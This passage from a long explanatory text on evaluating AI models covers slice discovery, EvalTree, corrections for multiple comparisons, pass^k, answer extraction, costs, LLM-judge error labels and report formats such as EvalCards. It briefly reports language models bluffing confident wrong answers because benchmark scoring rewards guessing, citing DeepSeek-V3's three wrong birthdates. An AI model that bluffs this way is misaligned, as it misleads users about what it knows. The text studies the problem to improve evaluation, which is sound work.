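Participants also couldn't tell whether a hypothesis was correct by how well it fitted the slice. Among hypotheses that matched at least 15 of the 20 photos, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two algorithms. This can happen because the algorithms look for errors, so a slice can leave out similar photos that the model got right. For example, a model that detects 200 snowy stop signs and misses 20 does well in snow, but a slice showing only the 20 misses would suggest that snow causes its errors.

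Participants also often disagreed with each other. Three people saw each slice, and they all gave the same explanation for only 25% of the algorithms' slices. For 30%, each person gave a different explanation.

This was a small study with students, one model and familiar objects, and an expert might do better with images from their own field. Whatever the exact percentages, an evaluator should test a hypothesis before acting on it by collecting cases that fit it, including those the model got right, and calculating the model's accuracy on all of them.

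Yang and colleagues built SemSlicer to collect the examples that belong in a slice. Suppose a developer suspects that a toxicity filter wrongly flags harmless comments about Muslims. A search for "muslim" or "islam" would miss comments that refer to them in other words. With SemSlicer, the developer types in the criterion, and a language model labels every comment in the dataset as matching it or not. Some labels are wrong, but Yang and colleagues found that even moderately accurate slices can show where a model underperforms.

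### EvalTree

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of the missing successes in another way. One-Eval's failure analysis sorts a model's wrong answers by type of error. EvalTree's five-step method instead sorts all the questions in a benchmark by the skill they need, without using the model's results, and only then checks where the model does badly.

1. **Annotate.** A language model reads each question with its solution and writes a phrase describing the skill required.
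2. **Embed.** Another model turns each phrase into an embedding.
3. **Cluster.** An algorithm tries dividing the questions into anything from 2 to 10 groups and keeps the division that separates them best. It then divides each group in the same way. The result is a tree, with the whole benchmark at the top and single questions at the bottom.
4. **Describe.** Working upwards, a language model summarizes the skills below each node (a branching point in the tree).
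5. **Test.** The user sets a threshold, such as 40% accuracy. At each node, a binomial test checks whether the model's accuracy is significantly below it.

EvalTree works from the top down, reporting a node as a weakness if both the node and every node directly below it with at least 20 questions fail the test. This keeps the descriptions specific. If a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at arithmetic, "algebra" would be a misleading label even if the average for algebra is low.

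A model's accuracy can differ widely between slices of the same benchmark. On MATH, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% of the questions about combinations and arrangements right, but only 49.1% of those that use trigonometry to analyse shapes.

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two other methods. TextDiff shows a language model 50 questions that the tested model got right and 50 that it got wrong, and asks for the tested model's likely weaknesses. QualEval sorts the questions into a flat list of skills. For one test, the researchers invented a model with ten known weaknesses in mathematics. It had a 70% chance of answering an ordinary question correctly, a 14% chance if the question involved one of the weaknesses, and a lower chance if it involved several. Each method then listed ten weaknesses.

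| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Precision here is roughly the share of flagged questions that involved a real weakness, and recall is the share of questions involving a real weakness that the method flagged. The other two methods had higher recall because they gave broad descriptions, such as solving equations in general, which also cover many questions that the model could answer. EvalTree also did better for most list lengths when the invented weaknesses were milder. However, the researchers worded the ten weaknesses much like EvalTree's own, which may have helped it.

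A more practical test is whether the list helps a developer improve the model. Zeng and colleagues had a language model write 128 training examples aimed at the weaknesses that EvalTree found, and retrained the tested model on them. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved from 48.7% to 52.4% on MATH. DeepSeek-Coder-Base 6.7B improved from 29.2% to 36.9% on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. On MATH, the gain was 2.5 times as large as from the same number of examples aimed at mathematics in general. On both benchmarks, the gains were also larger than those from examples based on TextDiff's and QualEval's lists. These are small, old models, and 128 examples is very few, so a developer with plenty of training data may gain less from choosing it carefully.

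EvalTree can also reveal problems with the evaluation itself. Zeng and colleagues applied it to Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. At one node, about communicating on sensitive subjects, small models such as Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4. About 20% of the requests there were toxic, compared with 5% overall. When one answer was toxic and the other wasn't, voters at this node chose the toxic one 87% of the time. GPT-4 ranked low because it refused toxic requests, which its developers would not consider a weakness.

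### Skills that cut across benchmarks

A single benchmark may have too few questions on a skill to give a useful result for it. *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-offs of Foundation Models* (Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) therefore combined 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks. GPT-4o solved each question step by step and named the skill used in each step. Grouping the questions by skill produced 278 slices with at least 100 questions each. People checked 640 of the skill labels and judged 95.7% of them relevant.

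GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three leading models of the time, had overall accuracies within 0.4% of each other. But Gemini was 18% more accurate than the average of the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law, so a chemistry lab and a law firm would want different models.

Those two gaps are among the largest from hundreds of slices, so they probably overstate the real differences. With 100 questions, an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Moayeri and colleagues did a fairer check by sending each question to the model that had done best on the relevant skills in all the other questions. This raised overall accuracy by up to 3.2%. The models therefore do differ somewhat in their strengths, but choosing a model for each question improves accuracy much less than the largest gaps suggest.

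### How often a weak slice appears by chance

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 90% on each of 20 separate slices, and each slice has 50 cases. On average, the model makes five errors per slice. The chance that it makes ten or more on a particular slice, for an accuracy of 80% or less, is about 2.45%. The chance that this happens on at least one of the 20 is

1 − (1 − 0.0245)²⁰ ≈ 39%.

So an evaluator who reports the worst slice has a good chance of announcing a 10-point weakness that doesn't exist.

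Some metrics make this worse because they use only part of each slice. The hospital's test set has 1,000 patients but only 50 positive cases. Dividing it into five equal age groups leaves about ten positive cases in each. Model B's sensitivity is 80%, and even if that is its true sensitivity at every age, there is a 47% chance that at least one group has a measured sensitivity of 60% or less. The hospital would need many more positive cases before it could compare age groups.

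The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of slices. With 20 slices, the usual 5% becomes 0.25%, and a slice of 50 cases needs at least 13 errors (an accuracy of 74% or less) to count as worse than 90%. This makes false alarms rare, but the test also misses more slices that really are worse. It would flag a slice with a true accuracy of 80% only 19% of the time with 50 cases, and about 88% of the time with 200.

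The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It allows some false alarms among the flagged slices but keeps their expected share below a chosen limit, such as 10%. The evaluator calculates a p-value for each slice, which is the chance of a result at least that bad if the slice is no worse than the rest, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 20 slices and a limit of 10%, the evaluator compares the smallest p-value with a threshold of 0.5%, the second with 1%, the third with 1.5% and so on. The evaluator then flags the slice with the last p-value that is within its threshold, along with all the slices before it.

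EvalTree makes no such correction. It tests each node at the 5% level, and Zeng and colleagues leave users to allow for this when they set the threshold. A tree for thousands of questions probably has hundreds of small nodes. With a threshold of 40%, a six-question node fails the test if the model gets all six wrong, which would happen 4.7% of the time even if the model's true accuracy there were 40%. Some weaknesses on a long list may therefore be due to chance.

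The list of weak areas seems more reliable as a whole. When Zeng and colleagues sorted new questions into the existing tree, accuracy on those that fell in weak areas was generally below the threshold. But this result covers all the weak areas together, so a developer who plans to spend money on one should check it separately.

### Confirming a slice on fresh data

Testing on fresh data is a simple check that works for any method. In the example with 20 slices, suppose the evaluator takes each slice that scored 80% or less, tests the model on 50 new cases from that slice, and reports the slice only if it scores 80% or less again. The chance of reporting a false weakness drops from 39% to about 1%. The new score is also a fairer estimate of how bad the slice is, because picking slices for their low first scores biases those scores downward.

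Fresh data matters most for slices discovered by looking through a model's errors. Correcting for multiple comparisons requires the number of slices tested, and nobody can count how many patterns a radiologist considered during that search.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) turns this into a procedure called JANUS. The evaluator first writes down a list of yes/no properties, such as whether a question is long, and splits the test set in half. On the first half, JANUS compares the error rates of questions with and without each property. It then shuffles the yes/no labels to see how large a difference chance can produce. If a property's difference is larger than chance would likely produce, JANUS tests it on the second half, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least 10 percentage points.

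JANUS was tested on Claude Haiku 4.5 with 160 questions about looking up codes in linked tables. The model's error rate was 65% on questions with long chains of lookups and 7.5% on the rest. JANUS confirmed this pattern and five others, four of which also involved long chains. It confirmed no patterns on samples from two public benchmarks.

The model may still have had weak spots on these two benchmarks, but they would be hard to detect with samples of only 150 and 115 questions. In simulations of the same size, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 5 to 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be about 36 points for one benchmark and 46 for the other to be confirmed in 80% of simulations.

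The shuffled labels also had no advantage over standard statistics. Benjamini–Hochberg with a limit of 10%, followed by the same check on the second half, confirmed the same six patterns. When the researchers removed all real patterns from the data, Benjamini–Hochberg reported a false one in 1.4% to 1.6% of trials, while JANUS did so in 2.6% to 8.5%. An evaluator can therefore use the standard method and put the effort into collecting more questions.

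### Pooling small slices

Sometimes there are no more cases to collect, because a disease is rare or a language has few speakers. The evaluator can then use partial pooling, which combines a slice's own result with the overall one:

estimate = w × slice accuracy + (1 − w) × overall accuracy.

The weight w is the variance of true accuracy between slices, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the slice's score due to chance. Suppose overall accuracy is 90% and the true accuracies of slices typically differ from it by about 3 percentage points. If a slice of 50 cases scores 80%, w is about 1/3 and the estimate is 86.7%. For a slice of 500 cases with the same score, w is about 0.83 and the estimate is 81.7%.

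This stops small slices from dominating the list of weaknesses just because their scores vary more. But it can also make a small slice with a serious problem look nearly normal. When a mistake could be fatal, as with the untreated pneumothorax patients, a low score on a few cases is a good reason to look at each of those cases.

### Which chatbots different groups prefer

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) uses partial pooling to study how preferences differ between groups of people. In the HUMAINE project, 23,404 people in the US and UK each talked to two anonymous chatbots at once and chose the better one. The study covered 28 models and 22 groups, defined by country together with age, ethnicity or politics. Each participant belongs to several groups, so the statistical model estimates an overall skill for each chatbot and an adjustment for each group,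 which it pulls towards zero when there is little evidence for it.

Age made the most difference to the rankings. A chatbot's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, came first with older people in both countries. Older people were slightly more likely to call a tie (12.5%) than the youngest group (9.7%).

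Ranks exaggerate some of these differences. Many lower-ranked chatbots had almost the same score, so a small change in preferences could move a chatbot up or down several places. But the groups were of similar size, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why age mattered about twice as much as ethnicity or politics.

A company whose customers are mostly retired would do better to look at the ranking for people over 55 than at the overall one. It's less clear why the two rankings differ. Participants chose their own topics, so older people may have preferred different chatbots because they asked about different things. Giving people of all ages the same questions would help to show whether their preferences still differ.

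## Diagnostic signals beyond correctness

A breakdown by slice can show that a model does badly on chemistry questions, but not why. Four other signals help narrow down the cause: how often the model guesses, how much its results vary between runs, whether software can extract its answers, and how much time and money it uses.

### Guessing and abstaining

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under this scoring, a model never improves its expected score by admitting ignorance. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while declining to answer always scores 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for "I don't know".

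Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who tune models for such benchmarks end up with models that bluff. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The incentive to guess follows from the scoring arithmetic, but how much bluffing it explains is less certain, because the paper doesn't test how changing the scoring affects a trained model.

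Their remedy is to charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to state the threshold t in the prompt. A model that answers with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

The expected score from answering is zero when p equals t, so the model gains by answering only if its confidence is above t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. The threshold t has the same function as the cost ratio c in a yes/no decision.

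Stating the threshold t in the prompt makes the comparison fairer. Without it, one model may answer more cautiously than another only because the two were trained with different penalties. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that training with a fixed penalty ties a model to a single threshold, and that the developers of one earlier method trained a separate model for each penalty.

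Accuracy can't distinguish a cautious model from a bold one. Suppose Models C and D each get 600 out of 1,000 questions right:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 600 |
| Wrong | 40 | 320 |
| Declined | 360 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 10% | 80% |
| Average score at t = 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Average score at t = 0.75 | 0.48 | −0.36 |

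### The AA-Omniscience results

The best-known measurements of guessing come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced its benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The firm reports accuracy, a net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to t = 0.5) and a "hallucination rate":

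hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined).

The denominator excludes questions the model answered correctly. A rate of 50% therefore means the model gave wrong answers to half of the remaining questions, which may be a small share of all questions.

When the benchmark came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The leading models now do far better, on harder questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first on net score, with 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 first on accuracy, with 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it second on accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, but its hallucination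 rate was 59%.

Based on the published figures, Fable 5.1 got about 22% of all questions wrong, for a net score of 46, while Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 scores higher with no penalty for wrong answers, but at t = 0.75 the same answers would give Carbon about 45 points out of 100 and Fable 5.1 about 2. They would tie at a t of about 0.35. A model told about the heavier penalty might decline to answer more often, so a proper comparison would test both with t in the prompt.

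How often a model guesses can also change a lot while its accuracy hardly changes. On the earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra was 4 points more accurate than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for Sol.

The rate is easy to misread on its own. A model that declines every question has a rate of zero, and in September 2026 Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The rate can also rise as a model improves. If a model gets 700 questions right and 120 wrong, and declines 180, its rate is 40%. If an updated version gets 900 right and 50 wrong, and declines 50, its rate rises to 50%, although users see fewer than half as many wrong answers. Reporting the number of right, wrong and declined answers is safer than reporting the rate alone.

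Some apparent guesses aren't errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a script that compares answers with a list of accepted ones can mark a valid answer wrong if it's missing from the list.

### Consistency across runs

Language models and agents can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. If an agent has the same chance p of success on every run, and the runs are independent, then over k runs

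- the chance of at least one success, often written pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ;
- the chance that every run succeeds, written pass^k, is pᵏ.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.9, at least one of k = 8 attempts is almost certain to succeed, but all eight succeed only 43% of the time. With p = 0.5, these probabilities are 99.6% and 0.4%. A programmer who has good tests can generate eight versions of a function and keep one that passes, so pass@k is the relevant metric. A company whose agent issues refunds without anyone checking needs every run to succeed.

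The 43% figure holds only if every task is equally hard. An agent that always solves the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest also averages 90%, but it succeeds eight times in a row on 90% of the tasks, so the average doesn't determine pass^k. With an average of 83%, like that of the language models in NIST's example, the rate of five successes in a row could be anywhere from 39% to 83%.

An evaluator has to run each task several times to measure how reliably a system succeeds. One measure is pass^k, the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed. If a system succeeds on 4 out of 5 runs of a task, 6 of the 10 pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^k for k = 2 is 60%. The evaluator then averages these estimates over all the tasks. This needs at least k runs per task, which gets expensive for agents that work for hours.

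Even evaluators who repeat runs often report only the average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says the firm runs each of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, three times and averages the results. An agent that succeeds on two of three runs of every task scores 67%, and so does an agent that always solves the same two-thirds of the tasks and always fails the rest. The share of tasks solved on all three runs would be 0% for the first agent and 67% for the second, and the firm could calculate it from the existing runs. The firm does report this measure, called pass^k, for AA-AnalystAgent, a set of 80 data-analysis tasks, with k = 5.

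Rabanser and colleagues object that success rates ignore how severe failures are, and this objection applies to pass^k too. An agent that fails one run in ten by asking for help is much safer than one that fails as often by refunding the wrong customer.

How much repeated runs differ also depends on the model's settings and the data it uses. Artificial Analysis runs reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6 by default, which lets the model vary its wording and reasoning. At a temperature of 0, the model nearly always picks its most likely next word, so repeated runs look alike whether they are right or wrong. Live data can make runs differ even if the agent behaves the same way each time. *LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this in a benchmark of 101 tasks that use online tools, such as finding rooms near a basketball arena. While the agent works on a task, a second agent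 follows a plan that experts have checked, so the correct answer comes from the same day's data.

### Answers that the grading script can't read

To grade thousands of responses, a script has to find the final answer in each. If it finds nothing, it usually marks the response wrong. Accuracy is therefore a product of two things:

accuracy = share of responses with a readable answer × accuracy on those responses.

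Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, measured how much this matters. They ran seven open models on four benchmarks with 238 questions each, using three styles of prompt. The official score came from a strict script that required a particular answer format. To diagnose failures, they also used a lenient one that searched the whole response for a likely answer. These are the results for Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, with the plainest prompt:

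| Benchmark | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | No answer found by strict script |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 30.3% | 84.9% | 0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 4.2% | 45.4% | 95.8% |
| MATH, levels 1–3 | 3.8% | 45.0% | 0% |

The strict script found an answer in just 10 of the 238 responses, and all 10 were right. Those were probably easier problems with short solutions, so the model's true accuracy is well below 100%, but it is clearly far above 4.2%. Someone who saw only the 4.2% would wrongly conclude that the model can't do school maths.

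Manik and Wang attribute the failures to missing final answers, formatting problems and long reasoning traces. Many of the failures may have occurred because the length limit cut the response off before the model reached an answer. Each GSM8K response was stopped after 512 tokens (short pieces of text, about four characters each in English), and Phi-4-Reasoning's responses averaged roughly 2,000 characters, so many must have been at or near the limit. If the limit was the cause, raising it would help, but improving the script wouldn't.

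The share of readable answers can be high even when the script extracts the wrong ones. On ARC-Challenge, the strict script found a letter in every response, yet the lenient script gave a score 55 points higher. The strict script had apparently often picked up the wrong letter, perhaps one the model mentioned while reasoning. One-Eval's extraction metric would give a perfect score in a case like this.

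The prompts contributed too. One style included instructions to think step by step and then return a single capital letter with no explanation. Manik and Wang tried a version that allowed up to four short steps, followed by the answer on a marked final line. Across four models and 500 ARC-Challenge questions, average accuracy rose from 57.9% to 89.3%. Extracting answers from the original responses with a different script gave 72.9%, so misread answers may account for about half of the gain, and the chance to reason for the rest.

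Mistakes in the set-up can also make a model look better than it is. In Manik and Wang's original version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the right answer was always option A, and Phi-4-Reasoning scored 99.6%. After they shuffled the options and corrected the prompt, the model scored 10.0%, below the 23.8% it would have scored by answering A every time.

The lenient score can be too high, since a script that searches hard enough may find a right answer that the model considered and rejected. The strict score is also closer to the performance a company will see if it needs output in a fixed format. A large gap between the two scores is a reason to read some responses before drawing conclusions about a model's reasoning.

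### Cost and time per solved task

Agents vary widely in running cost. On Artificial Analysis' overall index in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 at an average of $26.54 per task, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 at $4, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01. These figures appear in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园.

Those are costs per task attempted. A buyer who pays for failed attempts as well needs the cost per solved task:

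cost per solved task = average cost per attempt ÷ success rate.

An agent that costs $4 per attempt and solves 80% of its tasks costs $5 per solved task. One that costs $1 per attempt and solves 50% costs $2. These figures leave out the cost of cleaning up after failures, which can reverse the ranking. If each failure takes $20 of staff time, the average cost per task is $4 + 0.2 × $20 = $8 for the first agent and $1 + 0.5 × $20 = $11 for the second.

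The price per token is a poor guide to either figure, because models use different numbers of tokens. GPT-6 Astra launched at 2.5 times GPT-5.6 Sol's price per token but cost only about 60% more per task. It also matched Claude Fable 5.1's score on the index with about a third of the output tokens, and cost $3.26 per task compared with Fable 5.1's $7.63.

An agent that stops early saves money but may skip some of the work. On GDPval-AA v2, a set of realistic office tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its rating was about 45 points lower. Artificial Analysis doesn't say that the shorter runs caused the lower rating. Limits set by the evaluator can also lower success rates. When Yin and colleagues raised the maximum number of rounds from 15 to 25, success rates improved, even though the longest of their checked plans needed only 15 tool calls.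 Raising the limit beyond 25 helped little.

Costs also depend on the tasks. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, a page that uses version 4.1.1 of the index, lists an average cost of $1.67 per task for the model that cost $3.26 in the September comparison. The token prices are the same in both, so the difference presumably comes from the tasks. A buyer should measure costs on a sample of the work the agent will do.

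For models that run on a company's own hardware, speed and memory may matter more than the price of tokens. In Manik and Wang's study, Gemma-4-26B-A4B had the highest weighted accuracy, 77.6%, using 48 GB of graphics memory. The smaller Gemma-4-E4B reached 75.8% with 15 GB and answered about twice as fast. The difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant. The timings come from one type of high-end chip handling one request at a time, so they would differ on a busy server.

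### Labelling the causes of errors automatically

Reading hundreds of failed runs takes people a long time, so some evaluators use an LLM judge instead. The judge receives the task, a record of what the model did, the correct answer and a list of possible causes. It picks a cause for each failure, and the evaluator counts the labels. One-Eval's failure analysis uses labels such as instruction-following error and hallucination, but Shen and colleagues didn't check those labels in their test of 100 requests.

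Yin and colleagues' analysis of agents' logs shows what a useful list looks like. It has seven causes, each with signs that a reader can look for:

| Cause | Sign in the log |
|---|---|
| Ignored requirement | Nothing addresses part of the request |
| Overconfident self-solving | The agent answers from its own knowledge when it needed a tool |
| Unproductive thinking | The agent keeps rewriting its plan without acting |
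| Wrong tool | The agent calls a tool that doesn't fit the task |
| Syntactic error | The tool can't process the agent's input |
| Semantic error | The input is well formed but asks for the wrong thing |
| Output parsing error | The tool returns the right data and the agent misreads it |

Semantic errors were the most common cause of failure overall. They caused the best models to fail 16% to 25% of tasks and some weaker models to fail more than 40%. Llama 3.3 70B made syntactic errors on 48% of tasks, while the leading models made almost none. All of these models are now old, but the list of error types would work just as well for new ones.

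Evidence that a judge scores runs well doesn't show that it can explain them. Yin and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's scores with those of human experts on 30 tasks for each of six models. Agreement was above 0.85 for final results and above 0.78 for intermediate steps, where 1 is perfect agreement. But they compared only ratings from 1 to 5, and an expert and a judge can agree that a run deserves a 2 while blaming different steps. Luo and colleagues' test is more relevant because their model had to detect a particular kind of mistake, the misuse of metrics. It did much better when it had the logs and code.

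Even a fairly accurate judge can miscount rare causes of failure. Suppose 10 out of 100 failures are syntactic errors. If the judge labels 9 of those correctly but also labels 10% of the other 90 failures as syntactic, it will report 18 syntactic errors, and half of them will be wrong. Before trusting the counts, an evaluator should have people label a sample of failures without seeing the judge's answers, then compute the precision of each label.

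A label such as "logic error" is a hypothesis about the cause of a failure, even if people agree with it. A judge might well call one of Phi-4-Reasoning's unfinished maths solutions a logic error when the model may have just reached the length limit. Runs can also contain several mistakes. Yin and colleagues found that agents often spent extra rounds recovering from errors, so the first mistake in a log may have done no harm.

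An evaluator can test such a hypothesis by changing the suspected cause and running the task again. Manik and Wang did this by rewriting the format rule, and accuracy rose. If a judge blames an agent's failure on a wrong date in a search, the evaluator can correct the date and let the agent continue from there.

One success after the correction proves little, because an agent's results vary between runs. If the agent would have solved the task on half of its runs anyway, a useless correction will seem to work half the time. The evaluator therefore needs repeated runs both with and without the correction. Even 9 successes out of 10 with it and 5 out of 10 without it could be luck, since a useless correction would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 14% of the time. Trying the same kind of correction on many failures that share a label is better, and it also tests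 whether the label describes a real group.

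## What an evaluation report contains and who reads it

Someone other than the evaluator usually has to act on an evaluation's findings. That person may have ten minutes to read the report and little statistical training, so the order of the report matters nearly as much as its contents.

### The parts in order

A report written to inform a decision should start by stating the options and what result would justify each. The evaluator should write these criteria down before running the test, because it's easy to find a criterion afterwards that the preferred model meets. The criteria include the cost ratio, or a range for it, and who supplied it.

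The report next lists the metrics and gives a reason for each. If sensitivity is the main metric "because a missed gas leak could kill someone", readers can disagree with that reason, which they couldn't do if the report only listed the metrics.

The results come next, with their uncertainty. A margin of error can describe how much a score would change if the model answered the same questions again, or how much it would change with new questions of the same kind. Buyers usually need the second, since their users won't ask the benchmark's exact questions. NIST calls a model's accuracy across all questions of that kind generalized accuracy. It estimates this with a statistical model that also estimates each question's difficulty, and it tried the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

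The report then gives results for each slice, with the number of cases in it and whether the evaluator planned the slice in advance. Diagnostic signals come next, followed by sample cases. The samples should include some errors drawn at random, since hand-picked ones can make any model look good or bad.

The test conditions are the details someone would need to repeat the test, such as the model version, prompt, settings and who labelled the cases. The last part covers what would change the conclusion, so the reader can tell when to reopen the decision.

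### A one-page example

Suppose a housing association uses a language model to pick out urgent repair requests from tenants' messages and must decide whether to move to a new version. All the figures below are invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Replace version 1 with version 2? Replace it if regret is lower, except in any language group where version 2 finds fewer urgent requests. The repairs manager considers one missed request as bad as nine unnecessary same-day visits (c = 0.1). |
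| Recommendation | Use version 2 for messages in English. Keep version 1 for other languages until a larger test. |
| Metrics | Regret at c = 0.1 decides the matter, because it uses the manager's costs. Sensitivity and false alarms show where the difference comes from. |
| Results | 2,000 messages, 200 of them urgent. Version 1 found 160 and raised 180 false alarms. Version 2 found 180 and raised 216. Regret fell from 0.0270 to 0.0198, a difference of 0.0072 (95% interval 0.0021 to 0.0123). |
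| Slices, planned in advance | English: urgent requests found rose from 128 to 150 out of 160, and false alarms from 144 to 173. Other languages: requests found fell from 32 to 30 out of 40, and false alarms rose from 36 to 43. |
| Diagnostic signals | In 3 of version 2's 20 misses, the script couldn't read the answer and recorded "not urgent". Three runs gave the same label for 97% of messages. |
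| Sample case, drawn at random | A tenant wrote that the baby was cold and nobody had come about the boiler. Version 2 labelled the message a complaint. |
| Test conditions | Messages from April to September. Two managers labelled each one. Temperature 0, limit of 500 tokens, prompt attached. The counts come from the first run. |
| What would change this | A cost ratio above 0.36, or different results on winter messages, when more requests concern heating. |

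Version 2's accuracy is 88.2%, compared with 89.0% for version 1, so version 1 would have looked better if the report had given only accuracy. Version 2 finds 20 more urgent requests but raises 36 more false alarms. It therefore has lower regret when 20 × (1 − c) > 36 × c, which is true when c is below 20/56, or about 0.36. A manager who thinks a miss is only as bad as one unnecessary visit (c = 0.5) should keep version 1, and can see that from the same page.

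The interval comes from the messages on which the two versions disagreed. Version 2 found 26 urgent requests that version 1 had missed, and missed 6 that version 1 had found. It raised 76 new false alarms and avoided 40 old ones. The drop from 32 to 30 in other languages could easily be due to chance, but the association had agreed in advance to be cautious about those languages.

### From model cards to EvalCards

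The formats that researchers have proposed mostly document a model or a test, and include only part of what belongs in an evaluation report. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the best-known one, the model card, in 2019. This short document accompanies a model and describes its intended uses, its metrics and its results for different groups of people.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed model cards and three other formats to see whether they suit today's general-purpose models. Model cards predate such models, and their template doesn't link each ability to a benchmark, a prompt and a metric. FactSheets (2019) describe an AI service, which may combine several models. Datasheets (2021) describe a dataset, and BenchmarkCards (2024) describe a benchmark. Someone who wants all of one model's results, with the conditions under which each was measured, has to piece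 them together.

The EvalCard is meant to summarize an evaluation on one page. It lists the languages and types of input that the developer tested. Each score has a row giving the ability tested, the benchmark, the metric and the style of prompt. Separate sections cover safety tests and risk assessments by outsiders. Dhar and colleagues also want developers to provide a form for disputing a result and to name the team that will respond.

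They filled in cards for three models. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Chinese model, lists 11 scores for abilities such as maths and coding but omits the metric for six of them. Its safety section is empty. The card for OLMo 2, from an American non-profit institute, gives the metric for every ability score, but its section for outside assessments is empty too.

These blanks are useful because they show readers what the developer didn't report. But the card has no column for uncertainty, so readers can't judge whether a one-point difference between two models means anything. It also has no place for the decision or the consequences of errors.

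### How Evaluation Cards work

Reuel and colleagues released *Evaluation Cards*, a separate project with a similar name, in June 2026. They expected another form to go largely unfilled, as earlier ones had, so they built a tool that assembles records from existing databases. To decide what a record should contain, they drew 730 recommendations from 52 papers and interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists.

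The tool replaces the usual "model, benchmark, score" with a path of up to five levels. A claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH becomes:

| Level | Meaning | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A named collection that combines several benchmarks, if there is one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One dataset with its scoring method | MATH-500 |
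| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced maths |
| Metric | The rule that produced the number | Accuracy |

The 0.994 therefore covers one part of one version of MATH. The path makes it easy to catch the mistake of comparing this score with another model's score on the whole benchmark. The tool also has to match names, since different sources may list the same model as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4".

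It then calculates four signals, which describe how well someone documented a score and not how good the model is.

| Signal | What it checks | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record includes the temperature and the maximum response length and, for agents, the software set-up, plan and limits of the test | Leaves out random seeds and hardware |
| Completeness | How much of a 28-field description the benchmark has | Measures whether a field has content, not whether the work was rigorous |
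| Provenance | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and what known risks the benchmark carries | Relies on reporters to describe their own relationship to the developer |
| Comparability | Whether scores for the same model and metric differ by more than 5%, and which settings differ | Ignores differences due to chance |

The 5% rule is crude for small tests. On a 30-question benchmark, a difference of two correct answers between reports is enough to exceed it. A flag is therefore a reason to check the settings, but doesn't mean either report is wrong.

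Readers can switch between two views of the same record. The research view lists missing fields, differences in settings, and details such as which model acted as judge. The summary view, which is the default, is for regulators and other readers without technical training. It reports a missing prompt setting as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also states what each benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. All the policy specialists in the interviews had asked for clear takeaways because policymakers have little time for technical details.

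### What the audit counted

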